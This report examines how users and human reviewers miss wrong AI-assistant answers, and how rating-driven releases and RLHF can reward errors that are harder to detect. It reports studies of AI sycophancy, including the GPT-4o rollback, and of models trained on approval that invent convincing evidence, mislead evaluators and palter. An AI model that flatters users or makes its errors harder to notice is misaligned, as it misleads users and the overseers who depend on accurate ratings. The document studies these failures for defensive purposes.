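The best wrong answers to test with are real ones that the assistant has given, taken from a random sample that someone has checked against ground truth. Errors taken from complaints would make users seem better at noticing errors than they are, because users have already noticed them. If there are too few real errors, the company can make some. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) used a genuine and a false answer to each question, so that differences between topics would not distort the comparison. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) describes how to have a model rewrite an answer so that it keeps its style but becomes materially wrong. Someone still needs to confirm that the error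 is material and no more obvious than the assistant's usual errors.

Participants should be people who use the product, and the questions they read should be ones they might ask. Each person should see only one version of a given answer, and most of the answers should be right, because people who keep meeting errors will start looking for them. Participants should be free to follow links and search the web, as they could at home. Otherwise, the test measures only k, the share of errors that people recognise on reading.

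Asking about accuracy first would make people read more critically and lower their ratings. It is better to collect all the satisfaction ratings, in the wording of the live survey, and then go back through the answers and ask, "Is anything here wrong or missing that could change what you would do?" Such a specific question also reduces the risk that people judge relevance or tone instead of accuracy, as the evaluators in the study by Oliveira and colleagues sometimes did. Anyone who says yes should then say what is wrong or missing.

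Suppose 200 users each judge ten answers, two of which are wrong. These results are invented:

| | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments | 400 | 1,600 |
| Marked as wrong | 104 (26%) | 128 (8%) |
| Satisfied, among those not marked as wrong | 83% | 84% |

The detection rate is not simply 26%, because people also mark some right answers as wrong. Let h be the share of wrong answers that users mark as wrong, and f the share of right answers that they mark as wrong. If people who miss an error mark the answer as wrong at the same rate f, then h = d + (1 − d)f, which gives

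d = (h − f) / (1 − f).

Here d is (0.26 − 0.08) / 0.92, or about 20%. For the 13% and 5% that readers rejected in the study by Shekar and colleagues, d is only about 8%.

The company can check its estimate by counting only the people who correctly identify the error. If that figure is much lower, some users probably sense that something is wrong without knowing what. Counting these users makes sense if their doubt would lead them to check the policy, but not if they would ignore it.

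If all the judgments were independent, the margin of error on the 20% would be about 5 points either way. In practice it will be wider, because some people are more careful than others and some errors are easier to spot. The number of different errors also matters, because if 200 users all judge the same two wrong answers, the company learns little about any other errors.

The detection rate also needs to be weighted by topic. In the earlier example, users noticed 90% of login errors and 15% of refund policy errors. A test with equal numbers of each would give a detection rate of 52.5%. But only 600 of version B's 9,000 monthly errors were about logins, so its true detection rate is 20%.

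If the company knows both the error rate and the detection rate, it can estimate how many errors go unnoticed. The satisfaction figures in the table test another assumption of the calculation. People who missed an error were almost as satisfied as people who read a right answer and found nothing wrong with it.

The test can overestimate or underestimate how often users notice wrong answers. Asking people directly about errors makes them more alert than usual, which raises the estimate. But they aren't about to spend their own money based on the answer, so they may check it less than a real customer would. Afterwards, the company should tell participants which answers were wrong and give them the correct ones, as Jones and colleagues did.

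Real cases can help show which bias is larger. When a company finds a wrong answer in a recent conversation, it should contact the customer to correct it in any case. Before doing so, it can ask whether the customer noticed anything wrong with the answer and, if so, when. Even a few dozen replies would show whether the test result is roughly right for people with something at stake.

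## What happens when releases and training follow user ratings

A company that only reads its ratings may overlook wrong answers, but using those ratings to choose its next release or train its next model may lead to more of them. CSAT rises whenever fewer customers notice an error, so an assistant can get higher ratings by making fewer errors or by making errors that are harder to notice.

### Choosing a release by its ratings

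In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns each user to one of two versions of a product, runs both at the same time, and compares the results. A team that uses ratings to decide what to release tests a new version on a small share of users, releases it if they rate it higher than the current version, and builds the next version from whichever one won.

Suppose the team starts with version A from the earlier example and tests two candidates that are both as pleasant to deal with as version A (H = 80%, L = 20%). The figures are again invented.

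| | Version A | Candidate 1: fewer errors | Candidate 2: errors harder to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent answers with a material error (e) | 5% | 4% | 5% |
| Share of those errors that customers notice (d) | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| CSAT | 78.2% | 78.6% | 78.8% |
| Undetected errors per month | 2,000 | 1,600 | 3,000 |

Candidate 2 wins, although it is no more accurate than version A and leaves 50% more errors undetected. This can happen unintentionally. If a writer removes "I am not sure" from the assistant's replies because it sounds weak, customers may lose their reason to check the answers.

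The two candidates are a quarter of a point apart, and by the standard used earlier the team would need about 460,000 ratings of each to tell them apart. At a small company, chance or writing style would decide the test. A company whose consumer product has hundreds of millions of users can detect differences this small, and they accumulate over successive releases. If five releases in a row each cut the detection rate by a fifth without changing the error rate, CSAT rises from 78.2% to 79.4% and undetected errors double to about 4,000 a month.

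### Training a model on ratings

Training on ratings works like an A/B test, except that it chooses between individual answers instead of whole versions, and does so automatically and many times. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A reward model learns to predict their choices and can then score any answer. Developers adjust the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. They can also use thumbs ratings as a source of reward. Either way, the scores reflect what the raters could see, so if raters can't tell that "30 days" is wrong, they can't teach the reward model to mark it down.

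Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this process makes an assistant agree more often with users' false beliefs. Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or good judgment.

Suppose the boots customer writes, "I have 30 days to send these back, don't I?" To keep things simple, the assistant has only two possible replies, one that agrees and one that corrects her. Ideal training multiplies the probability of each reply by exp(β × score), where exp is the exponential function, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The number β measures how hard training pushes toward high scores. In the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into scores, the gap between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one answer to the other. Putting the two together gives

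new odds of agreeing = old odds of agreeing × (odds that raters prefer the agreeing reply)^β.

If the assistant agreed 20% of the time before training, the old odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. If raters prefer the agreeing reply 60% of the time, their odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. After training, the assistant agrees 27% of the time with β = 1 and 65% with β = 5, so a mild preference among raters can become the model's usual behaviour. If raters instead prefer the correction 60% of the time, training with β = 5 reduces agreement to 3%.

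The effect also depends on how often the model agreed before training. With β = 5, a model that agreed only 1% of the time would rise to just 7%, so training does less damage to a model that already gives the correct facts reliably. When there are many possible replies, the result depends on the average of exp(β × score) among agreeing replies and the same average among correcting replies. Training with a large β can then increase agreement because a few agreeing replies score extremely well, even if corrections score better on average.

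Shapira and colleagues also tested publicly available reward models. They took factual questions and added a mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", or had the user challenge the model's first answer. For each prompt they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies increased agreement with the false belief on prompts where the scores favoured agreement, and reduced it on the others. Optimising for human preferences can therefore improve or reduce accuracy, depending on the question.

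Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is stronger when the person who asks the question also rates the answer, because someone with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer the answer that repeats it. They have not tested this. If they are right, thumbs ratings are a riskier training signal than hired raters' judgments, because users rate answers to their own questions.

As a remedy, they also propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any reply that agrees with a false belief. They prove that the right penalty brings agreement back to its level before training while changing the model as little as possible. But someone has to know that the belief is false before applying the penalty, and user ratings don't provide that information.

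### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Good ratings can mislead, as OpenAI found when it updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the user feedback probably made the sycophancy worse.

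OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of test questions before release, generally looked good. So did its A/B tests, which measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. It did test for hallucination (made-up facts) and deception, but used the results more to track progress than to block a launch. OpenAI had to decide whether a few testers' impressions justified holding back an update with good test results, and chose to release it.

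The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said in its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

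OpenAI then said it would add sycophancy tests to its release approval process and treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, to try some updates on volunteers first, and to announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It doesn't show how much the thumbs signal contributed, because several changes went out together. The decision to launch is clearer evidence, since OpenAI says it launched the model because the users who tried it liked it.

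The fault was sycophancy, which only partly overlaps with factual error. An assistant that praises a bad business plan may not say anything false. The chatbot that told the boots customer she had 30 days was wrong without being sycophantic, because she had asked an open question. If she had suggested 30 days and the chatbot had agreed in order to please her, it would have been both. Excessive flattery is easier to notice than a wrong deadline, because users need no outside source to recognise it. OpenAI found its problem within days, but a model that had become worse at refund deadlines might have kept getting good ratings for much longer. Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction helps only if customers rate the answer after they have learned whether it was right.

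### Do users prefer the less accurate assistant?

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their system prompts. One prompt told the model to put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful. Two others told it to be mildly or strongly agreeable. The default version had no such instructions.

All four versions did about equally well on general knowledge questions, but they differed when a user repeatedly challenged the model's answers and argued for a wrong one.

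| Version | General knowledge | Accuracy after repeated challenges | Satisfaction compared with the accuracy-first version (5-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 53.0% | 81.9% | – |
| Default | 54.3% | 59.6% | +0.64 |
| Mildly agreeable | 53.6% | 44.7% | +0.47 |
| Strongly agreeable | 53.6% | 8.7% | +0.52 |

The satisfaction scores come from 200 people. Each used one of the versions to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard. The accuracy-first version averaged 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, while the default averaged 4.41 and 4.26. The table gives the differences after statistical adjustment, and all three are too large to attribute to chance. A company that A/B tested these two versions on user satisfaction would probably keep the default.

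However, the accuracy figures and the ratings came from different tasks. The policy questions had no correct answers, so the study could not test whether people prefer a wrong answer to a right one. The prompts may also have changed how warm the replies sounded, and Naveed and Fain could not separate the effect of tone from that of agreement. If tone explains the gap, a company could close it by training an accurate assistant to disagree more kindly.

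The two agreeable versions scored no higher than the default, even though they gave in to pressure far more often. A developer following the ratings in this study would have had a reason to reject the accuracy-first version but no reason to make the default more agreeable. In separate tests, the default already sided with the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time.

People who talked to the accuracy-first version also lost confidence in their opinions more often, in 13.9% of discussions compared with 3.6% for the default. Losing confidence can be a sensible response to a good counterargument, but it may not feel like good service. In a second study, 198 people used the four versions to get feedback on emails they had written. Their final emails were about equally good whichever version they used, so higher accuracy under pressure had no measurable benefit there.

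Ratings from a real product raise a similar concern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 500,000 interactions that users of the Claude assistant had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. An AI model classified the interactions by their potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions. For example, an assistant could distort a user's beliefs by confirming his unfounded suspicion that the police are watching him. In all three categories, interactions with moderate or severe potential for distortion had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average.

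The pattern changed when the conversation contained signs that the distortion had happened. Approval was well below average where users had taken on a value judgment that was not their own or had acted against their values. Some of these users regretted sending a message that Claude wrote for them. But approval stayed above average where users had adopted a false belief. Many of the unhappy users had found out that something was wrong, while users who still held the false belief had no reason to complain.

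The ratings don't show that distortion caused the approval, because each rating covers a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. Anthropic, which makes Claude, adds that people who give feedback may be unusual and that the rated conversations probably over-represent very good and very bad experiences. Severe potential for distorted beliefs was rare, at about one in 1,300 conversations in a broader sample, and rates were highest in personal subjects such as relationships and health. The result is therefore weak evidence of how users would rate a wrong answer about a tax form.

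Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out harmful replies of this kind and generated 32 replies to each. Choosing the replies that the reward model scored highest barely changed the share that were harmful. The raw thumbs ratings suggest that users prefer such replies, but the reward model's scores showed little preference for or against them.

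### Does training on feedback teach models to mislead?

The best-known experiment on this question dates from 2024. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and another to write computer programs. They paid evaluators to judge the models' work from before and after RLHF. Evaluators had three minutes for each question, with the story in front of them, and ten minutes for each program, which they could run and test.

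Evaluators approved the trained models' work more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points depending on the setup, but it was hardly any more correct. The share of wrong answers they approved rose from 41.0% to 65.1% on the story questions and from 29.6% to 47.9% on the programs. The evaluators put in at least as much effort as before. The trained story model invented more convincing evidence and stopped contradicting itself. The programs became harder to read, and some faulty ones passed every test the evaluators wrote.

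In the terms used earlier, e stayed about the same and d fell. But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the experiment's code (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, ICLR Blogposts, 2026). The code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer from what remained. The reward model was not given the story, so it could only judge whether an argument sounded good. The code also cut short about a third of the programming problems.

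Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the two versions of the story task, using a newer model, giving both models the full story and making a few smaller changes. They did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain the programming model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had not improved in the original setup. When they went back to the shortened stories but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The missing text therefore explains much of the failure to improve, but the choice of model or the other changes probably mattered too.

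Wen and colleagues defended the limited information as realistic, because human raters often can't check everything either. Chandna and colleagues replied that a developer would normally try to avoid such flaws, and that the paper had not mentioned them. They don't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they question how often this happens when developers train on the judgments of hired annotators, which they distinguish from user feedback.

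In customer service, a hired annotator can receive the returns policy along with the answer, but the boots customer rates the chat without having read the policy. The reward model similarly scored arguments without access to the story. The original result may therefore be a poor guide to careful RLHF but still a reason for caution about training on raw customer ratings. Nobody has tested this by repeating the whole experiment with real customers.

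*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar rise in approval after RLHF, with more than 80% of responses receiving the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. On one of its benchmarks, the responses also contained more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with literally true statements). Not all of these are factual errors, but a true statement that leaves out an important condition can be a material error.

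Training has changed since the earlier experiments. Sharma and colleagues note that developers now often add training examples generated from written principles, although human feedback remains central. Anthropic says sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next but has not disappeared.

### What user feedback can still contribute

Users do know things that a model misses. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested how much a user's comment helps a model repair a bad answer. They took good answers to 500 difficult requests, mostly about programming and mathematics, and had an AI model plant four kinds of error in them. In one example, it removed the condition from a database command for deleting inactive accounts, so the command would delete every account. Two models, the larger of which had planted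 the errors, then tried to improve the faulty answers, with and without a comment explaining how to fix the error. The researchers also ran the test on 1,000 real conversations in which users had complained or asked for a correction.

| | Problem fixed without the comment | Problem fixed with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, larger model | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors, smaller model | 42.7% | 77.9% |
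| Real conversations, larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations, smaller model | 26% | 53% |

Even a comment that indicated only that something was wrong, much like a thumbs-down, helped a little. In a smaller test, it raised the larger model's success rate from 86.3% to 89.7% and the smaller model's from 49.2% to 59.5%.

An AI judge often failed to pick the improved revision. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took the cases that the larger model had fixed only with the comment, and asked a stronger model to compare the revisions written with and without it. The judge chose the fixed one in 55% of the cases with planted errors but only 34% of those from real conversations. The revisions written without a comment changed style more, and the judge seemed to favour such changes. A company that replaced its users' comments with an AI grader could therefore lose information about real errors.

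The model that planted each error also wrote the comment on it, so the planted-error results show what feedback can do when it is correct. A screening model classified only 48% of real users' comments as applicable to other people asking the same question. For real conversations, the researchers measured whether the revision did what the user asked, not whether the result was true, and their automatic scores agreed only weakly with a human check.

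All of these comments were also about problems that someone had noticed, so they don't reveal errors that users miss, like the one in the answer to the boots customer, who would have written "thank you".

A plain thumbs-down becomes less informative as customers notice fewer errors. In the earlier example with 2,000 survey replies, about 13% of version A's negative ratings and 3% of its positive ratings were for wrong answers. For version B, the figures were 15% and 8%. A negative rating was more than four times as likely as a positive one to be for a wrong answer under version A, but only about twice as likely under version B. Support staff who read version B's negative comments would still find real errors to fix. But about 128 of the 180 wrong answers in version B's survey sample received a positive rating, so a company that trained its next model on those ratings would be rewarding wrong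 answers.

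## What reviewers catch when time is short

Many companies have staff approve AI drafts before customers see them. Suppose the shoe shop does this, and a clerk receives a draft reply with 12 claims she could check, such as the delivery date, the price paid and the number of days for returns. Each lookup takes 40 seconds, so checking all 12 would take eight minutes. She has two minutes, enough to check three. If one claim is false and looks no different from the rest, she has a one in four chance of catching it. If two are false, she has a one in 22 chance of catching both. These figures overstate her chances, since they leave no time for reading the draft and assume that every lookup gives a clear answer.

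In practice the clerk would start with whatever looks doubtful. In a badly written draft, a contradiction, a missing date or an "I think" may point her to an error. A fluent draft has few of these signs. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, readers gave a right answer a higher probability than a wrong one only about 60% of the time. If the clerk is equally good at sensing which claim is false, and checks the three she trusts least, she catches the error about 37% of the time. The models' internal probabilities scored 75% to 78% on the same measure, and a clerk who could see equally good probabilities would catch the error about 60% of the time. (Both estimates assume that her levels of suspicion follow one bell curve for true claims and another of equal width for false ones.) Training on human approval may remove more of these signs. In a disputed experiment by Wen and colleagues, the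 trained model stopped contradicting itself.

### Automation bias and the cost of correcting

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence or one's own correct judgment. A clerk shows it if she knows the returns limit is 14 days, reads "30 days" in the draft and decides that the system must have newer information. She doesn't show it if she simply runs out of time before she reaches that claim. People can also miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. If the draft doesn't mention that the shop won't take back worn boots, checking its 12 claims one by one won't reveal the omission.

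Fluent, assured language may well strengthen the bias, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no study that had tested this directly. The evidence about effort is better. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to verify. Correcting a draft also takes more work than accepting it, since the clerk can approve with one click but has to find the right answer, rewrite the sentence and perhaps explain the change to correct it.

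*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of this extra work on 2,784 online workers. Each worker checked ten greenhouse gas emissions figures, presented as AI suggestions, against tables from company reports. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves, so they controlled which ones were wrong. Half of the workers only had to mark wrong suggestions, while the other half also had to type in the correct figure. The results cover the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong suggestion.

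Workers who had to supply the figure marked fewer suggestions as wrong. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct suggestions. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, but that advantage disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between workers. Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of a reviewer, because a clerk who approves every draft without reading it is 95% accurate if 95% of the drafts are right.

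The kind of error made a much larger difference. Workers caught 82% of garbled figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they couldn't recognise without understanding the rules for reporting emissions. Each kind appeared in just a few tables, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other tasks. A clerk with the returns policy open would probably find it fairly easy to see that the draft had used the limit for full-price shoes, but harder to judge whether boots bought with a discount code count as sale items.

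Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of workers made no clear difference. The bonus was only 75 pence, and Beck and colleagues suggest that the workers may already have been doing their best. The experiment had no group working without suggestions, so it can't show how much the suggestions changed people's answers.

### What a deadline does

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments with a total of 1,372 participants, using seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

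Participants could consult a GPT-4o-based assistant shown next to each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short, confident explanation. In the first experiment, 121 people worked without the assistant and solved 45.8% of the puzzles. The other 238 had access to it and consulted it about half the time. They solved 71.0% of the puzzles when it was set to be correct and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, so access raised accuracy by about 25 points in the first case and lowered it by about 14 in the second.

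People with the assistant were also more confident in their answers, averaging 77% compared with 65% for people without it, even though about half of the assistant's answers were wrong. Their confidence did not clearly fall when they had faced more wrong answers.

In the first experiment, participants who consulted the assistant followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. Across all three experiments, they followed wrong answers 73.2% of the time, rejected them and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time, and rejected them but still got the puzzle wrong 7.1% of the time.

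The second experiment gave about half of its 485 participants 30 seconds per puzzle. The third paid about half of its 450 participants 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. Everyone did one puzzle without the assistant, for comparison. The accuracy figures below for right and wrong advice cover people who consulted the assistant at least twice.

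| Condition | Solved without the assistant | Solved when it was right | Solved when it was wrong | Followed wrong advice after consulting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2: no time limit | 46.9% | 80.0% | 20.4% | 74.6% |
| Experiment 2: 30 seconds | 32.6% | 71.3% | 12.1% | 72.3% |
| Experiment 3: no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 77.2% | 26.8% | 80.0% |
| Experiment 3: pay and feedback | 64.2% | 84.8% | 40.6% | 57.7% |

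The deadline made people less likely to find the right answer themselves, but no more likely to follow wrong advice. In the pooled data, people under the time limit rejected wrong advice and solved the puzzle in 6.2% of cases, about 12 percentage points lower than people without it. Shaw and Nave counted unanswered puzzles as wrong, so some of this drop reflects people running out of time. The consequences may be milder in a review queue, where a clerk who distrusts a draft can hold it back and ask a colleague, even if she doesn't know the right answer.

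Pay and feedback more than doubled the share of wrong answers that people rejected, from 20.0% to 42.3%. People also followed correct advice slightly more often, so they had not become suspicious of all advice. Still, most of them followed the wrong advice when they consulted it. The experiment can't separate the effect of pay from that of feedback. Feedback may well have mattered more, because Beck and colleagues' bonus had no clear effect without it, and feedback changed behaviour in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. A clerk normally gets no such feedback, since nobody tells her a few seconds after she approves a draft that it was wrong.

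The puzzles probably exaggerate the problem. The assistant gave the answer that people are already inclined to believe, and it was wrong half the time. People chose when to consult it, possibly when they were least sure, and it wasn't their job to look for its mistakes.

Hiring sceptics may help catch wrong AI answers, but it may not be enough. Participants who trusted AI more followed wrong advice more often, and the workers in Beck and colleagues' study who viewed AI less favourably caught more errors. In an experiment reported in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, though, most physicians followed an incorrect AI classification of patients however reliable they thought the system was.

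### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

The best evidence on trained reviewers comes from medicine. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals, more than half with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. They worked alone at first, then repeated the task two weeks later with estimates from a real AI system, which was accurate on about half the images. They had a ten-second countdown for half the images in each round.

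The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum needed for a common DNA test. In 38 of the 560 assessments made with AI, or about 7%, someone who had been right alone moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. In 29 others, a correct AI estimate fixed a mistake. The AI caused slightly more mistakes at the threshold than it fixed, although it brought the estimates closer to the truth on average.

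Wrong advice overturned a correct judgment in 19 of 280 assessments in each condition, with and without the countdown. The resulting estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. With only 19 cases in each group and a wide spread of errors, that gap could easily be due to chance.

The evidence is firmer that the pathologists relied more on the AI when hurried. Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance as the distance each person moved from their original estimate, divided by that distance plus the remaining gap to the AI's estimate. Someone who first said 20%, saw an AI estimate of 40% and settled on 30% would score 0.5. The average was 0.54 with the countdown and 0.48 without it, a statistically significant difference. However, *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes another pathology experiment in which time pressure weakened a different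 bias, where AI advice reinforced mistakes that the pathologists had already made.

The 7% figure is a share of all assessments, including many in which the AI was right or the pathologist had been wrong from the start. It is therefore a poor measure of how often reviewers abandon a correct judgment when the AI is wrong. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) report both rates in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They had 46 dermatology physicians answer 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing an AI answer with citations. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in the 48 cases where the physician had been right and the AI was wrong, the physician switched to a wrong answer 17 times (35%). Those 17 cases were only about 2% of all 736 decisions.

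Physicians gave up their correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought a citation supported the wrong one, compared with 2 of 25 when they saw no such support. The study required them to rate each source, so they had not ignored the citations. A hurried clerk who doesn't check claims that have a citation could therefore miss the false one.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

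Physicians with the faulty recommendations scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Since only half of the cases contained errors, this implies a drop of about 28 points on those cases if the two groups did equally well on the rest. The physicians had more than 12 minutes per case, so lack of time is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But both groups had AI recommendations, so part of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than from being misled by bad advice.

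*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. To add the warning signs that fluent text lacks, the trial showed half of the physicians ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic light based on the judgments of three other AI models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). A warning that directs reviewers' limited time to the doubtful cases seems to help, though it may work less well on real errors than on planted ones if the other models tend to make the same mistakes.

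### Experts doing their own work

There are reasons to expect most reviewers to do better than people solving puzzles or taking part in experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) compared studies of people working with AI recommendations. Nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Three of the nine tested experts on tasks like their own and found much weaker evidence of bias. The four that found none also tested experts on realistic tasks.

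Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the automation bias in earlier studies may come from participants who had no reason to review the advice properly. That is plausible, but the studies also differed in other ways. Most that found the bias asked people to predict the future, which is harder than checking a fact. The comparison also rests on few studies, and nobody randomly assigned experts to realistic or unrealistic tasks.

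Results for specialists vary widely. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists adopted harmful wrong advice in only 12 of 5,264 observations, while 477 diagnoses went from wrong to right. In contrast, *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong advice had a large effect. When the supposed AI suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

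Radiologists read mammograms routinely, so expertise and a familiar task are not enough to prevent the problem. Much of the contrast with the lung study probably comes from how often the advice was wrong. Dratsch and colleagues made 12 of the last 40 suggestions wrong and looked at those cases separately, while the lung figure covers all observations, 82% of which confirmed a correct diagnosis.

The order of work may matter too. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people rely more on a recommendation if they see it before forming their own view, and decide more accurately if they think about the case first. A clerk who approves drafts nearly always sees the AI's answer first. For the few claims that could cost a customer money, a company could ask her to enter the return deadline before the draft appears. This would take extra time but would also give the company a record of cases where she and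 the model disagreed.

### Rare errors are harder to catch

Like users, reviewers find fewer errors per hour of checking as a model improves. If one draft in 20 contains a false claim, and a reviewer spends two minutes on each draft and catches a quarter of those errors, she finds one about every two hours and 40 minutes. If a better model makes the same kind of error in one draft in 200, she finds one in almost 27 hours.

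A long run of good drafts may also make a reviewer more trusting. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied more on an algorithm after it had performed well, and made more errors when they saw its strengths before its weaknesses. In their own experiment, however, workers who first saw three correct suggestions were no more accepting afterwards than workers who first saw three wrong ones, though three tables is a very short record. Dratsch and colleagues made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility, but all of the radiologists saw them, so the study can't isolate the effect of that good start.

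The errors that remain may also be harder to spot. A team that fixes whatever its reviewers report will mostly fix errors that reviewers can recognise, such as garbled figures, and leave misapplied rules in place.

Improving the model is still usually worthwhile. Of 1,000 drafts from the weaker model, 50 contain an error, and the clerk misses about 37 of them. The better model makes only five errors in 1,000 drafts, so customers are better off even if she catches none. But it would be a mistake to assume that she still catches a quarter of the errors, especially if the company uses her approval to justify sending riskier kinds of answers.

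### Why approval rates and review speed are ambiguous

Companies often judge review by the approval rate, which is the share of drafts that staff accept unchanged, or by the override rate, the share that they change or reject. Let p be the share of drafts with a material error, d the reviewer's detection rate, and f the share of correct drafts that she changes anyway. If she changes or rejects every error she notices, then

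override rate = pd + (1 − p)f,

while the share of drafts that go out with an undetected error is p(1 − d). A low override rate can mean that p is low because the model is good, or that d is low because the reviewer is not paying attention.

In this invented example, a team reviews 10,000 drafts a month, and its override rate falls from 9.2% to 4.4% over a year. The last three rows are possible explanations for the fall.

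| | Wrong drafts | Wrong drafts caught | Correct drafts changed | Override rate | Wrong drafts sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year ago | 1,200 | 720 | 200 | 9.2% | 480 |
| Now, if the model improved | 400 | 240 | 200 | 4.4% | 160 |
| Now, if reviewers check less | 1,200 | 240 | 200 | 4.4% | 960 |
| Now, if reviewers edit only the tone | 1,200 | 0 | 440 | 4.4% | 1,200 |

The dashboard looks the same whether the number of wrong drafts sent has fallen by two-thirds, doubled or more than doubled. A manager who had just bought a better model would naturally credit the model. A rising override rate is also hard to interpret, since it could mean worse drafts, closer review or a new clerk who dislikes the house style.

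If reviewers recorded why they changed each draft, factual corrections could be counted separately from edits of tone. This would expose the team in the last row, but it would not distinguish a better model from reviewers who check less, because there are 240 factual corrections in both cases. A target for overrides would make matters worse, since reviewers could meet it by changing drafts that were already right.

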